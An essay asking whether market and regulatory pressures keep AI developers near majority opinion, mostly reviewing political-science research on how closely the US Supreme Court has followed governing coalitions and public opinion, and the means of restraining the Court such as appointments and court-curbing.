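# Do market and regulatory pressures keep AI developers near majority opinion, as politics does with courts?

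## What does it mean for politics to keep a court near majority opinion?

A supreme court and a company that develops AI models (a developer) both leave contested moral and political questions to a few unelected people. Judges decide whether a law on child labour or abortion stands. A developer's value choices include what its model says about abortion, which requests the model refuses and what customers may do with it. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s that a high court rarely stays far from the views of a country's rulers for long, because politicians appoint its judges, can threaten it and can change the law. Customers, advertisers, investors and governments also press on developers, but it is an open question whether they keep developers as close to majority opinion as politics keeps courts. The answer depends on what "close" means and close to whom, which scholars of courts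 have debated for decades.

### Judicial review and the countermajoritarian difficulty

Judicial review is the power of courts to strike down legislation that violates a constitution. The US Constitution does not explicitly mention it. The Supreme Court first used it against an act of Congress in 1803, in a dispute over a minor job. The Federal Judicial Center's *Marbury v. Madison* (2020) recounts the case. An outgoing president had named William Marbury a justice of the peace, but the new administration refused to hand over the paperwork, so Marbury asked the Supreme Court to order its delivery. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that Marbury had a right to the post, but held that the Court could not issue the order, because the statute allowing it to hear such a suit gave it more power than the Constitution did. In rejecting that part of the statute, the Court asserted its authority to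 review any statute.

People disagreed about that authority even before the case. In 1788 Alexander Hamilton defended it, arguing that judges can do little harm because they control neither the army nor the budget, while an opponent of the new Constitution, writing as "Brutus", called this authority an "uncontroulable power". The Court did not strike down another federal statute until the Dred Scott case of 1857, when it threw out a limit on slavery in the territories, partly to protect slaveholders' property.

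The countermajoritarian difficulty is the problem of justifying unelected judges who overrule elected lawmakers. The legal scholar Alexander Bickel gave the problem its modern name in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), and called judicial review "a deviant institution in the American democracy". Friedman (1998), in *The History of the Countermajoritarian Difficulty, Part One*, asks why, if democracy means that government responds to the popular will, one branch answers to no voter yet can overturn what voters' representatives decide. He says the problem became the central obsession of American constitutional scholars. But Lemieux (2005) calls the framework "transparently wrong in several respects", and objects in particular to picturing courts and legislatures in a zero-sum fight, with judges on the side of minorities and politicians on the side of the majority.

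The most influential reply predates the name. In *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that the supposed conflict seldom lasts, because the policy views dominant on the Court are "never for long out of ..." with those dominant among the country's lawmaking majorities. Dahl attributed this mainly to turnover, since a new justice had arrived every twenty-two months on average and presidents do not usually choose people hostile to their own policies. Dahl therefore expected the Court to lose to a determined majority on a major policy within a few years, and to win mostly against majorities that were weak, temporary or already gone. Dahl's count of the federal laws that the Court had struck down mostly supported this, although the Court and its opponents fought over child labour for a quarter of a century, which fits "never for long" only loosely.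 *The Supreme Court as a Strategic National Policy Maker* (Epstein, Knight and Martin, 2001) accepts the conclusion but argues that it holds mainly because justices anticipate what elected officials will do and adapt their decisions to it.

### Near to what?

Dahl's sentence is about lawmaking majorities, but people often repeat it as if it were about the public. There are at least three benchmarks for majority opinion, and a court can be near one and far from another.

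The governing coalition, the longest-lasting of these, consists of the parties and groups that together control the lawmaking institutions at a given time. Dahl called it the "dominant national alliance" and meant groupings that last for many years, such as the New Deal alliance that Franklin Roosevelt shaped. A lawmaking majority is narrower because it exists for a particular bill. It consists of the president and a majority of those voting in each house of Congress. Majority opinion is the view that more than half of a stated public holds, normally a country's adults, as surveys or referendums measure it.

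Dahl wanted to test the Court against the views of the national majority but could not, because scientific polling was too recent to cover most of the Court's history. Elections were no substitute, since only about 40 to 60 percent of adults voted, and a vote for a candidate reveals little about the voter's view of any one policy. So Dahl used the lawmaking majority as a proxy for the national majority, on grounds he called "somewhat uncertain." The available polls suggested that Congress was not markedly out of line with the public, if one excluded people with no opinion, who were often a large group. Dahl therefore tested whether the Court follows Congress and the president, and the claim that it follows the public needs separate evidence.

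These benchmarks do differ in practice. A coalition can hold office for years and still be unable to pass a law that many of its leaders favour. Dahl thought something like this probably explained why the Court succeeded with its decisions against racial segregation in schools. In his account, political leaders shared the underlying norm widely enough to protect the Court from a successful attack, but not in a way that produced a majority for legislation. The Court was therefore close to the coalition but ahead of any lawmaking majority. There may also be no majority for a court to be near, because national policy, in Dahl's view, mostly comes out of bargaining among minorities, and on many questions a large part of the public is indifferent.

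In *The Two Countermajoritarian Difficulties*, Bassok (2012) addresses the gap between lawmakers and the public, arguing that Bickel's phrase "the countermajoritarian difficulty" now covers two problems. The traditional problem is that judges who don't answer to voters strike down statutes passed by legislators who do, and the literal one is that judges strike down statutes that most people support according to polls.

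The two senses of "countermajoritarian" can give opposite answers about the same ruling. Suppose a parliament forbids shops to open on Sundays, surveys find 65 percent of adults against the ban, and a constitutional court strikes it down. The ruling is countermajoritarian in the traditional sense, because unelected judges have cancelled an elected parliament's law, but not in the literal sense, because most adults opposed that law. If the court instead upholds the ban, the ruling moves it closer to parliament but further from majority opinion, because it leaves in place a law that most adults oppose.

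Bickel treated the two difficulties as one, which Bassok thinks was natural in 1962. Pollsters did not systematically track public support for the Court's decisions until the 1960s, and before that people took Congress to be the voice of the public because they had no better measure. The distinction also limits Dahl's reply. Evidence that a court's rulings match the polls would resolve the literal difficulty but not the traditional one, because the judges would still be unaccountable.

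### How a developer makes value choices

No developer can strike down a statute, so the traditional difficulty has no exact counterpart in AI. The literal difficulty does have one, because a developer's choices can be close to majority opinion or far from it, and voters cannot remove the people who made them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2025) draws a different parallel, between judges and the models themselves. Judges extend precedents, and models extend training data, to situations that nobody foresaw. Caputo cites Bickel for the worry that anyone with such power may decide against the wishes of the people subject to it. That parallel is useful for asking how to bind a decision-maker with words. For studying outside pressure, the developer is the better counterpart to a court, because the developer loses the customer or the government contract and can then change the model.

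The choices usually start in a document. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company may propose changes, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Anthropic's equivalent for its model Claude is *Claude's Constitution*. According to its preface, Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, and many others contributed.

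Anthropic uses the constitution in training Claude and gives it final authority over its other guidance. OpenAI trains its models toward the Model Spec and tests them against it, but acknowledges that they do not fully match it, because training can lag behind a revision, teach something unintended, or carry over badly to new situations. A model may therefore behave differently from how its developer chose. Developers also set usage policies, which are rules about what customers may do with the product, and can enforce them by monitoring.

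Three examples give an idea of the range.

- A moral question: when a user asks Claude whether abortion is wrong, the constitution's default is balanced information and several perspectives, because people lack a moral consensus on the matter. To treat a question as open in this way is already a value choice.
- A refusal: OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives detailed instructions for building a bomb as something that the model should never provide.
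- A permitted use: OpenAI wants its model to help a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and counts it as a violation of the Model Spec if the model first asks the user to justify the venture ethically.

Many of these choices are only defaults. OpenAI keeps a small set of hard rules that no customer can override and lets users and business customers change much of the rest. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude change its even-handed approach to politics, within limits. A court's ruling on a statute is the same for everyone under it, but the same AI model may be closer to majority opinion in some settings than in others, depending on who set it up.

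Neither company describes its aim as matching the majority. OpenAI does not want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, since that would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Where full neutrality is impossible, Askell and Carlsmith hope for value judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". A position that 55 percent of adults hold and the other 45 percent detest would not meet that standard, even though it has majority support.

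A finding that politics keeps a court near majority opinion, or that markets keep a developer there, describes a constraint but doesn't endorse it. The argument for wanting the constraint starts from Bickel's complaint. Without outside pressure, a few unelected people can impose their own values on everyone who lives with the results. Outside pressure partly substitutes for the elections that judges and developers never face.

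*Korematsu*, which Friedman discusses in *The Will of the People*, is the standard example for people who fear a court that stays near majority opinion. In that case the Supreme Court upheld the wartime internment of Americans of Japanese descent. A 1942 Gallup poll had found people opposed to their return home after the war by 48 percent to 34. Courts with the power of judicial review are supposed to protect people whom a majority dislikes, and Chemerinsky (2012), in *It's Alexander Bickel's fault*, calls the attempt to reconcile that power with democracy "misguided and impossible".

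### Four questions about any pressure

Friedman pictures the Court as attached to public opinion by a bungee cord. The justices can move some distance away before the cord snaps them back. He complains that scholars have spent far too long on whether the cord exists and have hardly studied how far it stretches. Developers face several such pressures, and we have no reason to assume that they all pull toward the same position. Four questions let us compare these pressures with one another and with the one on the courts.

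1. Whose opinion does the pressure enforce? Even for courts the answer is not simply "the public's". Friedman observes that recent presidents, in choosing justices, have often been beholden to extremists in their own party.
2. How does anyone notice a departure? A supreme court publishes its rulings with reasons, and newspapers report the important ones. A model gives its answers in private conversations, one user at a time.
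3. What is the penalty, and how soon does it fall? Congress may need years to get round a ruling. A customer can cancel a subscription in a minute, but one cancellation costs a large company almost nothing.
4. How well can the target resist? Justices have life tenure and a public that largely respects their authority to interpret the Constitution. A developer may have loyal customers, patient investors or a product that buyers cannot easily replace.

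Detection, penalty and resistance together determine how strong a pressure is, but its direction depends entirely on whose opinion it enforces. If a company's best customers, or the ministry that buys from it, hold views that most adults reject, fast and severe pressure from them will drive the developer away from majority opinion more effectively than weak pressure would.

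## How closely have high courts followed governing coalitions and the public?

Dahl claimed that the Supreme Court is "never for long" out of line. Scholars can test part of this claim by measuring how long elected politicians take to restore a policy after the Court strikes it down. Dahl measured this for the federal laws that the Court had voided by 1957. Later scholars asked whether rulings move when public opinion moves, and then whether the public would have decided the same cases in the same way. Their answers differ a good deal. Nearly all of this research concerns the United States, so it tests the thesis mainly in the country Dahl was describing.

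### Dahl's count

In its first 167 years the Court struck down 86 provisions of federal law in 78 cases. Dahl concentrated on the 38 cases decided within four years of the law's enactment, because the majority behind an older law might no longer exist. He had no polls, so he took a law's passage as a sign that the country wanted it. Twelve of the 38 cases concerned the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's economic programme of the 1930s. Dahl judged how much each law had mattered to the majority that passed it, then looked at what Congress did after the Court struck it down.

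| What Congress did | Major policy | Minor policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed the policy result | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| Nothing | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Other or unclear | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 15 | 38 |

Congress eventually got the policy it wanted in 17 of the 23 major disputes, and it let most of the minor ones drop. The Court gained little from the other six major cases. Two concerned laws against former supporters of the Confederacy, and the members of Congress who backed those laws were already losing power. Two more concerned a price-control law that ended three days after the decision. In another, the Court exempted stock dividends from income tax, and a year later Congress taxed the actual income from such stock. In the last, the Court struck down the New Deal's industrial codes, which Dahl thought Roosevelt was relieved to lose.

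Dahl's case looks weaker on speed. Outside the New Deal, Congress overcame four of the major rulings in less than a year, but six others took a long struggle. The income tax that the Court rejected in 1895 needed a constitutional amendment, which the states ratified eighteen years later. Congress also had to keep rewriting its law on compensation for injured longshoremen, which the Court rejected in 1920 and 1924 and accepted only in 1932.

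The Court's longest delay was over child labour. In 1916 Congress used its power over interstate commerce to outlaw it, as part of President Woodrow Wilson's reforms. The Court struck the law down 5–4 in 1918. James McReynolds, whom Wilson had appointed, was in the majority, and Dahl thinks the dispute need not have happened if he had voted the other way. Congress tried again at once through its power to tax, and the Court struck that law down too, in 1922. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment, which several state legislatures quickly endorsed before resistance in the others stopped it. Congress did not pass another ban until 1938, under Roosevelt, and the Court upheld it in 1941, 23 years after its first ruling.

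Dahl counts this as a victory for Congress, which did eventually win, but the majority in 1941 was different from the one that lost in 1918. Few policies that politicians keep wanting for a generation stay blocked permanently, so with no time limit, almost any court will be counted as following politics eventually. The count supports the claim that the Court rarely defeats a major national policy permanently, but it is much weaker evidence that the Court does not hold out "for long".

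### What Dahl left out

A count like Dahl's, which covers only rulings that struck down acts of Congress, leaves out many of the Court's best-known rulings of the 1950s and 1960s. Those rulings struck down state laws and local practices, including segregated schools, electoral districts of very unequal size and official prayers in classrooms. Casper (1976), in *The Supreme Court and National Policy Making*, raised this objection and added that the Court can change a policy by interpreting a statute without striking any of it down. In 1965 and 1970, for instance, the Court read the exemption from military service for religious objectors so broadly that it covered people with no conventional belief in God.

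Events after 1957 also weakened Dahl's case. Casper counted 28 cases between 1958 and 1974 in which the Court struck down federal legislation, more than three times the yearly rate in Dahl's period. Dahl had found no federal law struck down under the First Amendment, which protects speech and religion. By 1971 the Court had voided part of a law on college facilities because it breached that amendment's ban on establishing a religion. Casper adds in a note that members of Congress may also write their bills to fit what they expect the Court to accept, which no count of struck-down laws can measure.

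Casper concludes that the Court has more influence over national policy than Dahl admitted. This doesn't show how far the Court stands from the governing coalition, since a court could decide a great deal while always agreeing with the country's leaders.

Defenders of Dahl have a fairly good reply about rulings against the states. Dahl thought the Court most effective when it sets limits for officials, agencies and state governments, and a national coalition may welcome judges disciplining a region that it cannot easily control by statute. Scholars who see the Court as part of a governing "regime" have built on this idea. Mark Graber argued in 1993 that lawmakers often leave questions that would split their own party to the judges. Howard Gillman showed in 2002 how late nineteenth-century Republicans used the federal courts to advance their economic programme. On these accounts, the coalition's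 leaders may want the Court to strike down a law.

However, if the Court serves the coalition when it upholds a law, voids an old law, voids a state's law, or settles a matter that divides the coalition, it is hard to name a ruling that would count against the thesis. The reply therefore needs separate evidence that the leaders wanted the result, or at least shared the principle behind it. Dahl could offer some for school segregation, but such evidence is much harder to find for school prayer.

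Baumgardner and TerBeek (2022), in *The U.S. Supreme Court Is Not a Dahlian Court*, go further than Casper and call Dahl's views of the Court "no longer defensible". Dahl wrote about alliances that governed for decades. Baumgardner and TerBeek draw on research that describes insecure majorities in Congress, a Congress that has lost much of its capacity to act, and a conservative legal movement that has built up its own network of lawyers and ideas. If that research is right, the Court has no lasting alliance to belong to, and Congress is poorly placed to respond when the Court departs from its wishes. Dahl allowed for exceptions in the short periods when one alliance is replacing another, but a transition that lasts for decades is too long to count as one.

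### Do rulings move with the public's mood?

None of this shows whether the Court follows the public. To study that, most researchers compare the political scientist James Stimson's index of "public mood" with the share of the Court's decisions that are liberal each term. The index combines answers to hundreds of repeated survey questions into one number for how liberal or conservative the public is at a given time. A decision counts as liberal if it favours, for example, a criminal defendant, a minority in a civil rights case, or the government when it regulates a business.

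William Mishler and Reginald Sheehan reported in 1993 that the Court followed the public mood after a delay. They thought this happened partly because elected presidents appoint new justices and partly because sitting justices adjust. In *Popular Influence on Supreme Court Decisions* (1994), an exchange between the two pairs of researchers, Helmut Norpoth and Jeffrey Segal reanalysed the data and found only the effect of appointments, which appeared as one abrupt and permanent shift in the Court's behaviour. Mishler and Sheehan stood by their result. In *The Least Dangerous Branch Revisited* (2004), McGuire and Stimson argued that earlier studies had measured the Court's output badly. Counting only the cases in which the Court reversed a lower court, they found the justices "highly responsive to public mood".

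Casillas, Enns and Wohlfarth (2011), in *How Public Opinion Constrains the U.S. Supreme Court*, tried to rule out the possibility that the same events move both the justices and the public. A crime wave, for example, might make both more conservative without either influencing the other. Their study of the terms from 1956 to 2000 therefore controls for the justices' ideology when appointed and for six influences on public mood: unemployment, inflation, inequality, the homicide rate, military spending and the liberalism of recent laws. With these controls, a one-point liberal shift in public mood raised the share of liberal reversals by about 1.6 percentage points at first, and by about one point once the effect had settled.

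That effect is not large. An ordinary swing in mood (one standard deviation, or about four points) moves the Court by about four percentage points, or two cases in a term with fifty reversals. A comparable swing in the justices' own ideology moves it by about 11.5 percentage points. The estimate for mood is also imprecise, with a standard error about half its size.

Casillas and colleagues found the effect in cases that the front page of the *New York Times* ignored, but no significant effect in those that it covered. They suggest that justices build public goodwill in obscure cases so that they can risk losing some in the cases they care about most. But a ruling may also reach the front page because it defies the public, and the difference between the two groups of cases was itself not statistically significant, so these results don't establish that the Court ignores the public on big questions.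 The political scientist Matthew Hall makes a different distinction in *The Supreme Court is constrained by public opinion* (2014), arguing that outside pressure constrains the justices less when they can count on others to carry out their rulings.

Epstein and Martin (2010), in *Does Public Opinion Influence the Supreme Court?*, examined 5,675 decisions individually so that they could account for the lower court's ruling in each. They estimated that the Court had a 59 percent chance of overturning a conservative lower-court decision in a civil liberties case when the public was at its most conservative, and a 71 percent chance when the public was at its most liberal. Replacing a very conservative median justice (the one in the middle of the nine) with a very liberal one raised the chance from 55 percent to 78 percent. Epstein and Martin consider the effect of public mood "quite large", though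 it reflects a shift across the full range of opinion over half a century.

Epstein and Martin are much less sure about the cause, which they write "is anyone's guess". The justices may worry about the Court's standing, or they may simply respond to the same events as everyone else. Casillas and colleagues' controls help separate these explanations, but they cover only six measured forces, which don't include slow changes in attitudes towards women or gay people. Johnson and Strother (2021), in *The Supreme Court's (Surprising?) Indifference to Public Opinion*, argue that no good empirical evidence shows the Court responding to the public at all. Harris (2019), in *Is the US Supreme Court a Driver of Social Change*, weighed 121 pieces of research and reached the opposite conclusion. The cause matters because justices who merely change along with society are under no constraint, so nothing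 would pull them back if their circle's views diverged from the wider public's.

The evidence is less mixed where voters choose the judges. Epstein and Martin note that studies of elected state judges tend to confirm the obvious point that judges who want to keep their jobs pay attention to voters.

### Putting the Court's questions to the public

Mood studies are also limited because they track how the public and the Court move but reveal little about how far apart they are. If both became five points more liberal, such a study would record a perfect match even if the Court had started far to the right of the public and remained just as far away.

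*A decade-long longitudinal survey* (Jessee, Malhotra and Sen, 2022) measured the distance between the Supreme Court and the public by asking representative samples of adults how the 10 to 12 most prominent cases of a term should come out. The survey ran in April of 2010, 2020 and 2021, with at least 1,500 people each time and 32 cases in all. The questions were about policy, not legal doctrine. One was whether employers should be able to fire people for their sexual orientation. In 2020, 83 percent thought this should be illegal, and the Court soon ruled that it was.

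A statistical model then places justices and citizens on a single line from liberal to conservative. The probability that person *i* sides with the Court's majority in case *j* is

Φ(β_j x_i − α_j)

where x_i is the person's position on the line, β_j is how sharply the case divides liberals from conservatives, and α_j is how hard the majority's position is for anyone to support. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Because β and α are the same for a justice and a citizen who answer the same question, the model can compare their positions. Zero on the line is the average American in that year, and one unit is a standard deviation of the public's views.

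The Court's ideological score was almost exactly zero in 2010 and still close to zero in 2020. By 2021 it was 0.73, to the right of roughly three quarters of Americans and about level with the average Republican. Amy Coney Barrett's replacement of Ruth Bader Ginsburg between the last two surveys was enough to move the Court that far, because it made Brett Kavanaugh the median justice in place of John Roberts.

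By April 2021 the Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress, so the Court had moved away from the average citizen and towards a party that had just lost power. This fits poorly with Dahl's view that the Court follows the governing coalition.

Jessee and colleagues found that dropping any one case barely changed their estimates. A harder problem is that the justices choose most of their own cases. *Public Opinion and Setting the Agenda on the U.S. Supreme Court* presents evidence that they vote to hear cases where their preferences match the public's and avoid cases where they differ. If so, surveys about decided cases make the Court look closer to the public than it would on a random set of disputes.

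The same team has continued the exercise as an annual survey, SCOTUSPoll. For the 2024–25 term, the public agreed with every major ruling in the survey, according to Wake Up To Politics' *The Supreme Court Is The Median Voter*. Some majorities were large, with 80 percent supporting age checks on pornography sites and 77 percent supporting letting parents withdraw children from lessons on gender and sexuality. The public split 51 to 49 on religious charter schools, and the justices tied four to four. Malhotra says that in recent years the Court has sometimes been in line with the median voter and sometimes with the average Republican, but "never more liberal than the public".

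FiftyPlusOne's *Major Supreme Court decisions this term are underwater with Americans* (2026) reports that, in SCOTUSPoll, a majority agreed with only 6 of 14 major decisions from the 2025–26 term, and agreement averaged 48 percent. But Marquette Law School (2026) found that majorities favoured 11 of the 13 rulings it asked about from the same term.

SCOTUSPoll and Marquette used different lists of cases and asked at different times. SCOTUSPoll asked in the spring, before most of the decisions. Marquette asked in July, and told people what the Court had decided before asking whether they approved. Wording also matters, because most people know little about these cases. One ruling went against a federal law that made it a felony for any "unlawful user" of illegal drugs to have a gun. When Marquette described that ruling, 61 percent favoured it. YouGov's *Half Americans disapprove of way Supreme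 Court is handling job* (2026) reports that 79 percent think people addicted to drugs should not be allowed to buy firearms. Those answers don't strictly contradict each other, since an occasional user is not an addict, but a pollster could use either question to judge whether the public agreed with the ruling.

Five of Marquette's 13 results are within the poll's margin of error of an even split, so the Court's tally could easily have been 8 or 13. A single term's score is therefore weak evidence that the Court has changed. The jump between 2020 and 2021 is stronger evidence because the same researchers used the same method in both years and the median justice changed in between.

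Approval ratings cannot replace these comparisons of rulings with public opinion. In July 2025, just after the term in which SCOTUSPoll found agreement on every ruling, Gallup recorded 39 percent approval of the Court, then the lowest on record. Approval fell to 33 percent in 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Public approval of Supreme Court drops to lowest level on record* (2026).

### Unpopular rulings that lasted

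Public opinion does not reliably pull the Court back, since some rulings that most people oppose have survived for decades. In 1962 and 1963 the Court barred state schools from organising prayers and Bible readings. Polls at the time found that most Americans opposed the decisions, and half a century later a majority still favoured daily classroom prayer. In 1989 the Court held that the Constitution protects burning the national flag as a form of protest. Polls that year and long afterwards found majorities for a constitutional amendment to permit bans, but none passed.

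Campaign finance is the third standard example. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court let corporations and unions spend without limit on independent political advertising. Polls soon afterwards found that a large majority of Americans opposed the ruling. In 2026 the Court also struck down a limit on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. A Marquette Law School poll found 53 percent against that decision and 47 percent in favour.

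These rulings were all unpopular, but they bear differently on Dahl's thesis. School prayer was a state and local practice, so the Court defied the public without striking down any act of Congress. *Citizens United* struck down part of an eight-year-old law that many leading Republicans had opposed from the start, so the Court opposed the public but sided with one of the two parties that alternate in power.

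Flag burning is the hardest of these cases for Dahl. Congress answered the 1989 ruling with a federal ban, which the Court struck down in 1990, less than a year after it passed. The lawmaking majority was recent, polls suggested that the public agreed with it, and Congress never restored the ban. The policy is hard to dismiss as minor, as a defender of Dahl might, because Congress has repeatedly voted on amending the Constitution to secure it.

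Three famous examples cannot show how common such rulings are, since people remember them for being unpopular. They do show that a large majority is not enough by itself to bring the Court back into line with public opinion, perhaps partly because many people accept being overruled. In a June 2026 poll, Verasight's *Where Americans land on the Supreme Court's power* (2026), 55 percent agreed that the Court should have the right to say what the Constitution means even when most people disagree with its decisions, but 54 percent wanted stronger means of controlling it.

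### Which benchmark fits best?

The evidence best supports the view that the Court follows the governing coalition, though over decades rather than years. This explains why the Court seldom blocks a major national policy permanently, and why it can defy the public on questions that divide the country's leaders or that they would rather not settle themselves. The Court follows the lawmaking majority of the day less closely, since it resisted several such majorities for more than a decade and completely defeated the one that passed the flag law.

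Majority opinion is the weakest of the three. The Court tends to move slightly in the public's direction, perhaps for reasons unrelated to pressure. It has been close to the average citizen in some years and well to the right in others. Some of the closeness may be a by-product of elections, since a coalition that keeps winning them is unlikely to be very far from the public.

Even the claim that the Court follows the governing coalition has become less secure. In 2021 the Court was closest to the voters of the party whose presidents had appointed most of its members, but that party was out of office. If control of government keeps changing while justices serve for decades, the Court will often be closer to a coalition that has lost power than to the one governing.

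This makes the courts an easy standard for AI developers to meet. For half a century, the Supreme Court has held a position on school prayer that most adults reject, so a developer could do the same on another issue and be no further from majority opinion than the Court has been on that one.

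## By what means are courts held back, and when do the means fail?

Elected politicians can bring a court back into line by choosing its new members, threatening to change the institution, passing a law or constitutional amendment that undoes a ruling, or not carrying the ruling out. The Democrats who took power in 2021 did not bring the Supreme Court back into line. All of these methods have worked at some time, but most require more agreement among politicians than is usually available, and appointments also require an empty seat.

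### Appointments

Appointments can work quickly. In 1870 the Court struck down a law that made paper money legal tender for debts. The next year, as American Heritage recounts, the Court reversed itself with the help of two new justices, one of whom filled a seat that Congress had just added.

Dahl expected ordinary turnover to do the same thing more slowly. One new justice joined the Court every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to appoint about two in a four-year term and was almost certain to tip the balance on a normally divided Court within eight years. Dahl put the chance of at least one appointment within three years at three in four. Franklin Roosevelt waited four years for his first, and the odds against so long a wait were four to one. Dahl thought that with average luck Roosevelt's battle with the Court would never have happened.

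Roosevelt's side may have caused some of that bad luck. Soon after he took office, Congress cut retired justices' pensions, halving Oliver Wendell Holmes's from $20,000 a year to $10,000. According to doc.surf's *Judicial Procedures Reform Bill of 1937*, the cut seems to have discouraged at least two older justices, Willis Van Devanter and George Sutherland, from retiring. Both later voted against much of the New Deal.

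Justices now arrive less often than in Dahl's day. The dates in the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Supreme Court Nominations* show twelve new members from October 1990 to June 2022, on average about 35 months apart. Six of the eleven gaps lasted about 20 months or less, but nobody joined the Court for eleven years after 1994, or for almost seven after 2010. Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama therefore appointed two justices each in eight years, while Donald Trump appointed three in four years. A generation earlier, Jimmy Carter appointed none in a full term.

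The main reason for the slowdown is that justices stay longer. The sixteen who left in the twenty years before Dahl wrote had served about 14 years on average, and the twelve who have left since 1990 had served about 28. The average gap between vacancies on a court of nine is roughly the average length of service divided by nine, so 28 years of service means a vacancy about every three years. Replacing five justices, a majority, takes a little over nine years at Dahl's rate and more than fourteen at the recent rate. Neither party has held the presidency continuously for that long since 1953.

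A vacancy also does little for a new coalition if the departing justice timed it so that a president from their own side would fill it. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump Ready If Any Justices Retire Early, Citing Ginsburg*, Trump describes a "theory" that justices of a certain age should give up their seats while their own side has the presidency. Anthony Kennedy, a Republican appointee, retired under Trump, and Stephen Breyer, a Democratic appointee, retired under Joe Biden. Antonin Scalia died under Obama, but the Republican Senate refused to consider Obama's nominee, and Trump filled the seat. Of the four seats filled since 2011, only Ruth Bader Ginsburg's passed from one party's appointee to the other's, because she died in office under a Republican president and Senate.

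Ketanji Brown Jackson filled the latest vacancy on the U.S. Supreme Court in June 2022, the most recent date in the Court's *Oaths Taken by the Current Court*. Trump had made no appointment in his second term by the midterm elections of November 2026. Stanton (2026) reports in *Samuel Alito's missed opportunity* that Democrats won a Senate majority in those elections and could then block any nominee. The two oldest conservative justices, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, were 78 and 76 at the time. Kruzel (2026) puts the average retirement age of justices since 2000 at about 80.

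It isn't clear that either man is timing his exit. In Roll Call's *Replacing Alito on the court?* (2026), Michael Fragoso, a former lawyer for the Senate's Republican leader, says that if Alito took the politics seriously, he would have left while Republicans had a comfortable majority. The conservative lawyer Ed Whelan thinks both are making "an implicit bet that they will live long enough" for a later Republican president to replace them. The wait could be long, since experts cited in *GOP's losses will raise pressure on conservative Supreme Court justices to retire* (Jouvenal, 2026) think Republicans may have no realistic chance of winning back enough Senate seats until 2033.

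Dahl assumed that a president could fill a seat when one opened. If hostile Senates now routinely hold seats open, presidents will be able to appoint justices only when their party also controls the Senate. Casey Burgat, a political scientist whom Roll Call interviewed, doubts that this is sustainable when majorities are so thin and change so often.

### Threatening the court

Politicians who cannot wait for a vacancy can turn to court-curbing, which means proposals or laws that would reduce a court's powers, budget or independence, or change its size. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Control over the Supreme Court* lists current proposals, including changing the number of justices, removing whole categories of case from the Court and requiring a supermajority of justices to strike down a law.

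Roosevelt made the best-known attempt to restrain the Supreme Court in February 1937. He had just carried 46 of the 48 states, and the Court had been striking down his programme for two years. He asked Congress for the power to appoint an extra justice for each one over 70 who did not retire, up to six. Six justices were already old enough, so he could have had a Court of fifteen almost at once.

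The Court then started to uphold laws of the kind it had been rejecting. In March it upheld Washington State's minimum wage for women by 5–4, although ten months earlier it had struck down New York's by the same margin. Justice Owen Roberts had changed sides, which people called "the switch in time that saved nine". In April the Court upheld the federal law protecting trade unions, and in May it upheld the new system of old-age pensions.

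The timing counts against that story, because the justices had voted on the Washington case in private on 19 December 1936, seven weeks before Roosevelt announced a plan he had kept secret from nearly everyone. The historian William Leuchtenburg still thinks political pressure mattered. The vote came six weeks after Roosevelt's landslide, and people had been talking about curbing the Court for some time. Members of Congress introduced 37 bills to do so from 1935 to 1937. The legal historian Barry Cushman gives more weight to legal ideas. As early as 1934 Roberts wrote an opinion that let states regulate prices, and Congress drafted its later laws more carefully than its first ones.

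The plan can't have caused Roberts's December vote, but it may have affected his votes in April and May, and it is hard to tell how much the election affected any of them. In March Congress let justices retire on full pay, and Van Devanter left in June. In July the Senate sent the bill back to committee, which killed it, although Roosevelt's party held about three quarters of the seats. By early 1940 Roosevelt had appointed five justices in the ordinary way, and this turnover made the Court's change permanent.

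Most court-curbing bills fail. Up to 1957, members of Congress had introduced 165 and passed nine. In *The Separation of Powers, Court Curbing, and Judicial Legitimacy* (2009), Clark argues that these bills matter even when they fail, because justices can treat a burst of them as a sign that public support for the Court is slipping. Clark interviewed justices and former law clerks, then built a formal model in which justices care about the Court's public standing and members of Congress attack the Court when their voters are unhappy with it.

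To test the model, Clark collected every court-curbing bill from 1877 to 2006 and found that the Court struck down fewer federal laws when Congress was more hostile. Several later studies had similar results, and the effect seems strongest when public support for the Court is already falling.

This evidence may be weak because the Court strikes down so few federal laws. In *Interpose Your Friendly Hand*, Whittington (2005) counts just over 150 federal policies rejected in the Court's whole history, less than one a year, compared with more than 1,100 from states and local governments. Members of Congress also write bills to curb the Court in reaction to controversial rulings. If fewer such rulings follow, the justices may have become cautious, or an unusual run of cases may simply have ended.

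The most popular reform today, fixed terms for justices, would probably require a constitutional amendment. In a May 2026 poll by Marquette Law School (2026), 79 percent of adults favoured fixed terms, including 73 percent of Republicans. Congress could add justices by ordinary law, but the public split 50–50 on that, with 62 percent of Democrats in favour and 61 percent of Republicans against.

Other pollsters get lower figures than Marquette. Strength In Numbers' *Two-thirds of Americans want term limits for Supreme Court justices* (2026) reports two-thirds support for term limits, and Navigator Research's *Following Callais* (2026) found 40 percent of registered voters in favour of expanding the Court, though that was still more than opposed it. Marquette's two answers add up to 100 percent, so unsure respondents probably had to choose a side, which may explain part of the difference.

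Fixed terms would do more than any threat to restore the system Dahl described. Under the usual proposal, the nine justices would serve staggered eighteen-year terms, so a seat would open every two years and no justice could time a retirement to suit a party.

### Undoing a ruling

When the Court has only interpreted a statute, Congress can rewrite it. In 1976 the Court decided that a ban on sex discrimination at work did not cover pregnancy, and in 1978 Congress passed a law saying it did. In 1980 the Court held that people who claimed a voting system diluted minority votes had to prove that officials intended the dilution. Senate Democrats cite Congress's response, a 1982 amendment to the Voting Rights Act that let judges look at "the totality of circumstances" instead.

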